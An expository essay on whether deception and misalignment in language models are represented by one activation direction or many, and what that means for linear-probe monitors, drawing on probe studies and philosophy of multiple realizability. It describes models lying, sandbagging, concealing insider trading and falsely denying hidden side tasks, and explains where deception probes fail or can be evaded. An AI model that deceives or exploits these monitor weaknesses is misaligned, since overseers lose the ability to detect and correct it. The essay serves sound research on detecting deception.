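# Whether Safety-Relevant Concepts Are Realized in One Place or Many Inside AI Models

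## What it means for a model to hold a concept in one place or many

A language model predicts what comes next in a text through a long series of calculations. Anyone who runs the model can record the intermediate results, and some safety monitors use them. These monitors compare the numbers the model computes during a conversation with numbers from earlier examples of lying, refusal or harmful intent, and raise an alarm when the two are similar. This method relies on a concept like deception producing similar numbers each time it comes up, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

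These monitors are attractive because they need little computation beyond what the model already does. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors for cyber-attack requests that perform about as well as a separate language model reading the same prompts, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Google now runs detectors of this type in Gemini. But detectors trained only on short prompts did badly on long ones.

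The problem can be much worse for lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a detector trained on statements made under an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive. It was tested on a different sort of lie, in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question when earlier checks had shown that it does know. Given one such lie and one honest reply at random, the detector scored the lie higher only 12% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. A detector built the same way from a later stage of the model's computation usually scored the lies above honest replies, but it caught none of them when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

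The model may do something different internally when it feigns ignorance than when it follows an order to lie. Or it may do the same thing both times, and the detector may have learned an incidental feature of its training examples. Wording is an obvious candidate for that feature. Of the model's 139 lies in this test, 125 were denials of knowledge, and Al Zami and colleagues found that a rule that checks only whether the reply's text denies knowledge ranks lies above honest replies about 92% of the time. A detector that tends to score denials higher or lower than other replies will therefore do very well or very badly on this test, whatever it has learned about lying.

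### From activations to an alarm

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass each token through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers. At each one it computes a list of 8,192 numbers per token, and the list for one piece of text at one layer is an *activation*. (For a whole reply, researchers usually average the lists over the tokens.)

An activation can be pictured as a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A *direction* is a fixed line in that space, and an activation's position along the line gives a score. A *subspace* is the part of the space that one or more directions span, such as the plane spanned by two. Most of the space goes unused. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its data have fewer than 100 effective dimensions.

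A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from activations, and a *linear probe* uses one direction per layer. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) use a common recipe to train a deception probe. They take about 200 simple factual statements and feed each to the model twice as its own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The reply is the same both times, so any difference between the two sets of activations must come from the instruction. They also discard the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the..." without the word that makes the sentence true or false.

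The plainest way to get a direction out of two such sets is to subtract the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. Logistic regression, which is more common, adjusts the direction step by step until it separates the sets as well as it can. Either way the product is a list of weights *w*, one for each number in the activation *h*, and a constant *b*. The score of a new reply is

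*w*·*h* + *b*

which means: multiply each number by its weight, add up the products, then add *b*. A *single-direction monitor* raises an alarm when this score passes a threshold.

A two-dimensional example shows how that can go wrong. Suppose honest replies average (1, 1) and instructed lies average (3, 2). Subtracting the honest average from the lie average gives *w* = (2, 1), and *b* = −5.5 puts zero halfway between the two averages. The average honest reply then scores 2×1 + 1×1 − 5.5 = −2.5 and the average instructed lie scores 2×3 + 1×2 − 5.5 = +2.5, so a threshold of zero separates them. Now suppose the model lies in some other way, with an activation of (0, 4). This lie scores 4 − 5.5 = −1.5, which correctly ranks it above the average honest reply but is still below the threshold, so the detector misses it. A lie at (0, 2) would score −3.5, lower than the average honest reply. The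 Llama detectors failed in both ways, depending on the layer.

### What the usual measurements can show

The standard measure of ranking is the *AUROC*, or AUC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. AUROC does not depend on where the threshold is set, but the threshold matters a great deal for an alarm, because nearly all traffic is harmless and even a small error rate produces many false alarms. So developers tend to fix the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, at about 1% and then count how many of the real cases they still catch.

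*Transfer* is how well a probe trained on one type of case works on another type, which may be quite different. In a case study, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on instructed deception and tests them on models that deny knowing an answer, choose a different answer from the one they give under neutral conditions, or claim the opposite of their established self-description.

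Probes' performance on new kinds of data ranges from perfect to worse than chance. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history without an error. But the test used a small model and only twelve facts per subject, and the lies shared a template that the probe may have learned instead of anything about lying. Natarajan and colleagues tested one probe on ten datasets and got an AUC of 0.984 on one and 0.374 (chance is 0.5) on another, in which a model under pressure misstates facts it knows.

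How well a probe transfers to new cases, whether good or bad, does not prove whether a concept has one shared trace or several. With a few hundred examples in a space of thousands of dimensions, many directions fit the training data, and training finds only one of them. As Ying and colleagues point out, a probe may fail on new cases because training missed a general direction that exists.

A probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. To find out, researchers alter the model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations, and *ablation* removes one. When Ying and colleagues steered a model along directions specific to one type of truth, its confidence in correct answers rose relative to incorrect ones. Performance got slightly worse when they steered along a direction that separated true from false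 across all the types, even though that direction had looked best as a detector.

### Realizers

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about a similar problem, concerning minds and brains rather than deception and activations. They often illustrate it with household objects such as mousetraps. A mousetrap is anything that catches mice. One trap uses a spring and a bar, another uses glue, and the two mechanisms have almost nothing in common. Each trap is a *realizer* of the kind "mousetrap", meaning the lower-level thing that, on a given occasion, plays the role that defines the higher-level kind. Endicott (2005), in *Multiple Realizability*, states that a realizer is sufficient for the higher-level property but not necessary, because something else could have played the same role.

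Two things can differ and still realize the same kind in the same way. The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro count digital and analogue watches as different realizations of a watch, but not two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length (*On Multiple Realization*, Blog of the APA, 2017).

Deception suits this treatment because its usual definitions describe what it does and leave open what happens inside the model. *Strategic deception* is deliberately causing a false belief in someone in order to reach a goal. Because intent is hard to establish, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trains its probes on the narrower concept of a *knowing falsehood*, a statement the model makes while believing it false. This excludes misleading truths and deliberate omissions. Either concept might pick out a single kind of behaviour but correspond to several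 different patterns of activations.

*Multiple realization* occurs when one higher-level kind actually has realizers of different kinds, while *multiple realizability* is the mere possibility of this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates both with memory. Humans have memories because of the hippocampus and bees because of mushroom bodies, which would be a case of actual multiple realization. Memory in an implanted silicon chip is so far only a possibility. The possibility is enough for some philosophical arguments, such as Hilary Putnam's argument that pain cannot be identical with any one kind of brain state. But it is a weak reason to distrust a lie detector, because someone deciding whether to rely on one needs to know whether the monitored model will actually use more than one mechanism to lie in the conversations it has.

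The same literature also distinguishes types from tokens, which are individual occurrences of a type. The string "1 1 2", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, contains two types of numeral but three tokens, because the type "1" occurs twice. (Tokens in this sense are not the word-pieces that a model processes.) A monitor processes only individual occurrences of a behaviour, such as particular lies. Relying on a single direction means assuming that occurrences of one type of behaviour also belong to one type of activation.

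### Across models, across contexts, and at a single moment

The variation can occur at three scales, and they matter very unequally to someone running a monitor.

It can occur between systems. An octopus and a human may both feel pain with very different nervous systems, and Llama and Google's Gemma may both lie with very different activations. This is mostly harmless. Researchers train a separate probe for each model as a matter of course, as those behind *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* did for four of them, so a difference between models costs some extra training and hides nothing. (A developer who trains a model further has, for this purpose, a new model and should check the probe again.)

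Multiple realization can also occur within one system, from one context to the next, and this is the kind that threatens a monitor on a single model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the corresponding case in brains, where one nervous system realizes the same mental state differently at different times, as the more radical form of multiple realizability. The philosopher Terence Horgan thought it might hold even "given the structure of his central nervous system at a single moment", with a person's wiring fixed and only the activity free to vary. A deployed model is ordinarily in that condition, because its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same from one conversation to the next and only the text changes. If different texts lead it to deceive through different activations, a probe trained on one context can miss lies in another, and its results in the first context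 will not reveal the problem.

The remaining possibility is that several realizers are present together, during one and the same reply.

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, an essay on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models), mentions that a single model might use different algorithms depending on how someone phrases a question, or might have redundant mechanisms for the same thing. *Alternative realizers* are different realizers that the model uses in different contexts, while *redundant realizers* are present at the same time. The two-dimensional example shows why the difference matters. Detector A is the monitor from before. Detector B comes from the same subtraction, applied to honest replies at (1, 1) and the other kind of lie at (0, 4), which gives *w* = (−1, 3) and *b* = −7.

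| Reply | Activation | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 1) | −2.5 | −5 |
| Instructed lie | (3, 2) | +2.5 | −4 |
| Other kind of lie | (0, 4) | −1.5 | +5 |
| Lie with both changes at once | (2, 5) | +3.5 | +6 |

The two middle rows show alternative realizers. Detector A misses one and detector B misses the other, so only a *family of detectors* (several probes whose outputs feed one alarm) catches both. In the bottom row the realizers are redundant, so either detector is enough on its own.

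Redundancy can mislead an experimenter. Ablating A's direction from the last reply moves its activation to (−1.6, 3.2), where B still gives it +4.2. A model with redundant realizers could likewise go on lying after one direction is ablated, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the direction had never mattered. Real models show something similar. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on several types of truth together, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the procedure. Each of the first five directions, all at right angles to one another, separated true from false with high accuracy across all the types. This shows that the information can be read in five places, but not that the model uses five mechanisms.

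### Four positions

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model represents the intention to deceive in particular parts of the system or throughout it. There are four main views. The simplest is that one direction represents deception in every context, and a probe that fails to transfer has failed to find it. The second is that models represent deception differently in different contexts, which fits Natarajan and colleagues' claim that deception is too varied for any universal detector. Ying and colleagues argue for a third view, that general and context-specific directions exist in the same space. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* raises a fourth possibility, that strategic deception arises from the working of the whole system, so that no direction or set of directions corresponds to it.

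## The case that one direction is enough

### Why a network might use one direction

The idea that a single direction represents deception in every context comes from the more general *linear representation hypothesis*. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) describes this hypothesis as the view that models often represent high-level features as directions in activation space. Researchers have found directions that represent whether simple statements are true, and Arditi and colleagues found one in 2024 that influences whether a model refuses a request.

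A shared direction would also let a model apply what it learns from one kind of lie to others. Later layers read an activation much as a probe does, by multiplying its numbers by weights and adding up the products. Suppose a model is about to say something false and several later steps depend on this, such as keeping the story consistent and leaving out details that contradict it. If every lie moves the activation the same way, weights trained on one kind of lie also work for the others. If bluffs and feigned ignorance use separate directions, the model has to learn these steps for each from separate examples. But this argument only applies where the model goes on to treat the cases alike, and it isn't obvious that a bluff in a game and a denial of knowledge require the same next steps.

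One direction is sometimes enough for a monitor even if the model uses two. In the two-dimensional example, honest replies average (1, 1), instructed lies (3, 2) and the other kind of lie (0, 4), and detectors A and B each miss one kind. A detector with the single direction *w* = (1, 1) and *b* = −3 gives honest replies an average score of −1, instructed lies +2 and the other lies +1, so it catches both kinds with a threshold of zero. Most of the evidence that one direction is enough concerns monitors, which doesn't establish that the model itself uses only one.

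### From facts about whales to insider trading

The best-known evidence comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They introduced the method that Natarajan and colleagues used, in which a model repeats simple facts under an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They applied it to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and compared several ways of finding the direction. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression was best at telling deceptive replies from unrelated text.

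They then tested the probe on situations unrelated to blue whales. In one, the model conceals insider trading. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on both. This is impressive because the training examples contain no trades or evaluations. The activations of a model told to be deceptive and those of a model hiding a trade must have something in common.

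However, the probe may be detecting something other than deception. It sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and later tests found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues cite Levy (2024), who concluded that similar classifiers mostly separate the recall of facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Such a probe could give a simulated stock trader a high score just for playing a part.

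The alarm rate is also less impressive than it first looked. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. (They also found that it did little better than guessing on models that had learned to lie through fine-tuning.)

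That correction does not change the AUROC, and the two measures can differ by much more. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. A few harmless turns with very high scores are enough to cause this.

### Blaming the training data

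Someone who believes in a single direction can reply that these probes had bad training data. If honesty and obedience nearly always go together in the training examples, logistic regression will readily use obedience, and the resulting failures are weak evidence about whether a deception direction exists.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, provide the strongest support for this reply. They had three models answer questions while playing 15 characters with false beliefs, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This is a generous use of the word, since a model playing a flat-earther isn't obviously trying to fool anyone, but a user who reads the answer is misinformed either way.

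Most existing probes did reasonably well when the lies and the true answers followed different prompts, with the lies after "You are a staunch flat-earther" and the true answers after "You are a helpful assistant." But a probe can pass that test by detecting which prompt was used. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also put both answers after the flat-earther prompt, so that the probe couldn't rely on the prompt to tell them apart.

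Another test checked whether probes track truth or obedience. The model got a sum, such as 7 + 6, with an instruction to answer in square brackets. The right answer came in round brackets, (13), and the wrong answer in square ones, [11]. A probe that tracks truth should score (13) higher, but almost all the existing probes scored [11] higher, as a probe that tracks obedience should.

The new probe is also linear, and its training set consists mostly of simple statements about city locations, Spanish translations and chemical symbols, together with their negations. Most importantly, the set also includes yes/no questions that the model was instructed to always answer wrongly. For these questions, the lie follows the instruction and is also the answer the model was more than 99% likely to choose, so the probe can't rely on obedience or likelihood to identify the truth. The AUROCs below are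 for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Wrong answer obeys the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, plus instructed wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Simple facts only | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts under honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
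| Role-play with a motive to deceive or be honest (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| 129,776 replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |

The perfect score in the last column is expected, because the training set was designed to produce it. The middle column is better evidence, because the new probe's training data included no characters with false beliefs. The new probe also scored at least 0.900 in both character tests on two of Google's Gemma models. I take this to mean that flawed training data causes an unknown but probably large share of the failures of single directions.

 

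However, the tests use single-sentence lies that imply yes or no, which are very different from concealing a trade over several turns. Other confounders probably remain, too. On Gemma 4, an older probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect at separating truth from obedience and likelihood, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

Results from larger and more varied training sets give the view some further support. If models represented different lies along unrelated directions, a flexible probe should beat a linear one by a wide margin once it has seen enough kinds of lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained both types on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources and tested them on AI agents carrying out hidden side tasks. On most of the larger models, the linear probes came within 0.05 AUROC of the most complex ones. The exception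 was Kimi K3, where the linear probe scored 0.89 and the best probes 0.98.

Part of this uniformity may come from the monitor. After each of the agent's actions, Hollinsworth and colleagues insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". This turns every kind of sabotage into the same kind of lie, a false denial. One direction could therefore be enough to detect the denials even if detecting the acts themselves would take several. Their linear detector also averages over up to six layers, with a separate direction for each.

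### Formats, model families and languages

In *Rift*, probes transferred perfectly between lies about different school subjects, but those lies all shared one template, a fiction game. The author, Petr Nyoma, therefore added a second format, in which the model must bluff the user into believing something false. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other, within the same model family, had a mean AUC of 0.873. This is the result in *Rift* most relevant to monitoring, because a monitor watches one model in many situations.

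Comparing model families takes an extra step because their activations differ in length and their dimensions don't correspond. Nyoma ran 48 neutral prompts through each model and described every other activation by its *cosine similarity* to the activations from those prompts. (Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposites.) This turns an activation from any model into a list of 48 numbers. Probes trained on one of three families and tested on another had a mean AUC of 0.933, which fell to 0.821 when the format changed as well. A probe trained on lies in English about capital cities made no ranking errors when tested in Russian, Chinese, Spanish or German.

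These models are small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the Llama model in Apollo's work. The lying prompts were also longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to the same length. The results across languages held up, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. Nyoma could not tell whether the probe had been relying on length or the filler had disrupted Phi-3. The padded prompts also still use the fiction game, so even the results across languages may reflect the template.

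The direction also did not control lying. When Nyoma added it to the activations of an honest model, none of eight attempts produced a coherent lie, and subtracting it from a lying model never made that model tell the truth. The probe may have been detecting a by-product of lying, or the intervention may have been too crude.

Zolfaghari's experiment is a reason to be wary of perfect scores in general, because it suggests that a probe can transfer to new subjects and still fail on new wording. Zolfaghari compared models fine-tuned on correct answers with models fine-tuned on plausible wrong ones. Probes separated the two almost perfectly, and in four of five models their AUC was above 0.99 on exam questions from a different dataset. But when Zolfaghari merely reworded the original questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

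### Convergence after harmful training

A different kind of evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues, who introduced the term, trained a model on insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning on different harmful datasets changes a model in the same way. They extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model by subtracting one average activation from another. The directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, whereas the similarity between unrelated directions in a space this large would be close to 0. Intervening with one model's direction also suppressed misbehaviour in another.

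In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the same convergence in the model's components. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They then examined 368 *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token to another. They copied each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activation towards misalignment.

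Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models. If the rankings had been unrelated, the expected number of such heads would be about 0.001. Haseeb and Tahir then did the reverse, restoring the original outputs of each misaligned model's top five heads. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model. Restoring random heads from the same layers made much less difference, and in the finance model the rate rose slightly, to 55.3%.

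These rates come from only nine test prompts, with 16 answers to each. The three models also share a base model, so their heads initially had the same functions, and the overlap is weak evidence about models built on different base models. The medical model kept more than half of its misbehaviour, so other components must contribute to it.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) proposes that the convergence occurs because the shared structure exists before the harmful training begins. Before any harmful training, Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical replies under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded the differences in its activations. The subspaces found in four subject areas overlapped. Removing the shared subspace throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing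 a random subspace of the same size had no effect. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. Each area's subspace had four dimensions, and the overlap was about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical, so this is a shared region more than a single direction.

The convergence also has limits. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions produced by different training data. In the Olmo model, the average similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Format alone accounts for some of this difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code and trained a Qwen model on it, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the one from the original advice.

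Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. So the similarity that Soligo and colleagues found seems to hold among datasets that resemble ordinary requests for advice, but not for harmful training in general.

All of these studies compare separately trained models, whereas a monitor must work on one model in different contexts. They support the single-direction view indirectly, by suggesting that a base model has a shared mechanism for bad behaviour that different kinds of training can activate. They don't show that deception in particular relies on this mechanism.

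### The argument from neuroscience's success

Philosophers who doubt that mental states have many different realizers have made a similar argument from the success of brain research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions by Jaegwon Kim and John Bickle. Researchers study vision in macaques to learn about vision in humans, and brain scans find activity in common areas when different people perform the same task or one person repeats it. These methods should produce very little if the same mental state has radically different realizers from one brain or occasion to the next. Since they produce a great deal, the realizers probably don't vary much.

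Defenders of multiple realization often respond that after a brain injury, other tissue can take over a lost function. Those who side with Kim and Bickle reply that this reorganization follows a regular course and that the recovered ability is usually worse than the original. This leaves it unclear whether the new tissue realizes the same function or a poorer substitute.

A closely parallel argument applies to probes. When a probe trained on simple facts detects concealed insider trading, the simplest explanation is that the two cases have something in common inside the model. The argument is stronger for language models in one respect, because all their contexts share a single set of weights. But it also depends on a record of success, and that record is much less consistent for probes than for neuroscience. Success also shows similarity only at the instrument's level of precision. A brain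 scan measures areas containing many thousands of neurons, so the same area could be active on two occasions while its neurons do different things.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) argue that people who see multiple realization everywhere tend to describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Such people call whatever an octopus and a human feel "pain" because the two behave in loosely similar ways, but then count every small difference between their nervous systems as a difference in kind. If mental and brain states are described at the same level of detail, they argue, mental and neural types match across species. They cite research on vision, which relied on mechanisms shared across species to work out what the parts of the visual system do.

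The same complaint applies to talk about deception in language models. "Deception" covers bluffing, sandbagging, false denials and misleading omissions, while an activation is a list of thousands of numbers. It would be odd if such a broad word corresponded to an exact pattern in such a long list. A direction is a much coarser description than the full list, because it ignores every difference that doesn't change the score. Detector A, for instance, gives the activations (3, 2) and (2, 4) the same score, +2.5.

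We can match the grains by describing activations more coarsely or deception more finely, and the two options lead to different monitors. Describing activations more coarsely favours a single direction, but a description coarse enough to cover all lies may also cover fiction and role-play, as the Apollo probe's false alarms suggest. Describing deception more finely might give each type of lie its own direction. Bechtel and Mundale could count that as a success, since every mental type would then have one neural type, but a monitor would need a detector for each type of lie.

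## The case that different contexts use different representations

### Putnam's argument

Bechtel and Mundale were answering a line of argument that goes back to a 1967 paper by Hilary Putnam, reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). Putnam opposed the theory that pain simply is a state of the brain, in the way that the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its moving molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his argument as two premises and a conclusion:

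1. At least some mental kinds, such as pain, can have realizers of different physical kinds.
2. A mental kind that can have realizers of different physical kinds is not identical to any one of those physical kinds.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The second premise follows from what identity means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* illustrates this with units of mass. Having a mass of 1 kilogram and having a mass of 2.2 pounds are the same property, so nothing can have one without the other. If Alexander's pains occur with the firing of one type of nerve fibre and Madeleine's with the firing of another, then pain can occur while one or the other type of firing is absent, so it can't be identical to either.

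The first premise is an empirical prediction. To support it, Putnam pointed out that his opponents would have to find a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in exactly when they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. He accepted that such a state might exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with almost the same structure, so evolution might also converge on one state for pain. But their theory was supposed to cover every mental state, so a single exception would refute it, and Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that hunger or some other state would be one.

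His opponents could avoid the objection by counting "state A or state B" as a single physical state, but he thought this too ad hoc to take seriously. The approach is more reasonable in monitoring, where an alarm that fires on A or B is just a set of detectors. The practical difficulty is that someone has to know about B before they can train a detector for it.

The first premise requires that there be no interesting physical property that all the realizers share and nothing else has. Showing that the realizers are made of different materials is not enough to establish this. As Ned Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism*, objects made of wood, metal and glass have different microscopic structures but can still have the same temperature, because their molecules can have the same average kinetic energy.

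A difference between activations proves very little if it leaves their scores along a direction unchanged. Someone who wants to refute the single-direction view has to show that every direction either misses some lies or gives high scores to statements that aren't lies.

### Multiple realization in a single system

Philosophers such as David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim replied to Putnam by narrowing the claim to each species, so that pain is one physical state in humans and another in octopuses. Lewis compared this to a lottery, where "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" contradict each other unless they refer to different weeks. The same approach works for AI models when researchers train a separate probe for each one.

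Matching each mental kind to one brain state per species stops working if the brain states vary within one individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to Block, who argued in the late 1970s that mental kinds narrow enough to match one brain state each would be too narrow to support psychological generalizations. *Species-Specific Properties and More Narrow Reductive Strategies* (Endicott, 1993) adds evidence from brains. Children use both hemispheres for language until they are about five, most adults rely on the left, and a brain injury can move a function from one area to another. The paper also adapts an example from Jerry Fodor that doesn't involve injury. A person can pay a bill by signing a cheque or by handing over cash. The hand movements and the brain activity behind them differ, but psychologists may count both as the same act.

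David Armstrong found it "truly bizarre" to suppose that the physiology of pain changes from one occasion to the next. If it did, he thought, we could always divide pain into narrower types until each one matched a single brain process. Endicott takes this division to its limit, narrowing human pain to Sally's pain and then to Sally's pain at 2 a.m. on April 27, 1991. That last type has only one member, so it supports no predictions about other cases. A set of lie detectors could have the same problem, with each one fitting only the lies in its own training set.

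Horgan took the idea furthest, writing in 1993 that "multiple realizability might well begin at home," though he stressed that nobody yet knew whether it did. Unlike variation caused by childhood development or injury, the variation he had in mind doesn't require the brain itself to change, so his version is the one that applies to a deployed model with fixed weights.

Even this version has to pass Block's test. The molecules in a sealed container of gas constantly change position and speed, so a single temperature has countless microscopic realizers from moment to moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how John Bickle and others use this example against Horgan's side, because temperature is still a textbook case of a property that physics reduced to one quantity.

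### From brains to neural networks

Some AI safety researchers argue that the computations in neural networks are also multiply realizable, meaning that a network can represent the same concept or carry out the same behaviour in many ways. If they are right, finding the mechanism in one case gives little assurance that the network will use it in the next.

The dispute is about whether one set of weights does the same thing through different activations, so it can't be settled by pointing out that a language model is a program and programs run on many kinds of hardware. Moving Llama to a different chip changes the physical realizer, but the activations stay practically the same and a probe works as before. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, suspect that a similar argument from hardware, applied to minds, explains why so many philosophers still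 find Putnam's conclusion obvious. They deny that a state must be multiply realized just because it is computational.

Better evidence comes from experiments that remove parts of a model. When McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed layers from a language model during a factual recall task, the rest of the network typically restored about 70% of the original output. Research on evading monitors also suggests that a model can keep behaving harmfully while its activations look harmless.

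These results are strong evidence that networks have more than one way to do the same thing. But compensation after damage resembles the recovery of function after a brain injury, and an undamaged model may never use the substitute. The best available evidence on how often a model switches between realizers in ordinary use comes from training probes on one kind of deception and testing them on others.

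### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B to find out what affects a deception probe's performance. They varied the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the facts that the model repeated, the layer, and which tokens they averaged over. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. The layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

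They conclude that these probes detect the intent behind a deception rather than its content, since it hardly matters whether the facts concern whales or history. This is plausible, but the fact that the instruction pair explains 70.6% of the variance doesn't show that different lies need different probes. The pair would still explain most of the variance if some pairs produced good probes for every kind of lie and others produced bad ones for every kind. The instruction pair is also the only thing that differs between the honest and deceptive training examples, so its large effect isn't surprising.

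The comparison between datasets is more informative. Natarajan and colleagues took 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including bluffs, white lies, evasion and forgery, and had Claude write a pair of instructions for each. For example, the deceptive instruction for concealment is "Conceal how you know things or omit relevant context." They added 34 pairs that phrased the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways, then tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies.

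The probe with the default instructions had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721. Picking the best of the type-specific probes separately for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The gains were very uneven:

| What the model does | Default probe | Best type-specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convinces a user of something false, on instruction | 0.984 | 0.985 |
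| Writes disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeats a lie about a known fact when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately does badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Misstates a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The default probe scored only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had scored above 0.96 on it in the much larger Llama model. How well one direction detects a lie evidently depends on the model as well as on the kind of lie.

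The 0.797 is an upper bound because it comes from choosing each probe after seeing its score. The highest of 16 scores will be above a typical one even if the probes differ only by luck. To test for this, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so luck doesn't explain most of the differences. But anyone choosing a probe this way needs labelled examples of the lies they want to catch.

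A fairer test is to name the type of deception in advance. Natarajan and colleagues generated a separate dataset for each of the 16 types and ranked the probes on each one. The probe made for that type beat the default in 12 cases and ranked in the top three in 8, compared with about three expected from random ranking. Knowing the type therefore helps, but for the other 8 types at least three probes designed for something else did better.

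The probes were also less distinct than their names suggest. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.97. The 16 types fell into four groups, one of which contained only "counterfeit", the invention of fake sources. The taxonomy describes how people deceive each other, so there was little reason to expect a model to have one direction for each type. Natarajan and colleagues accept that part of what their probes detect is a shared signal of deceptive intent, which counts against a strong reading of their title.

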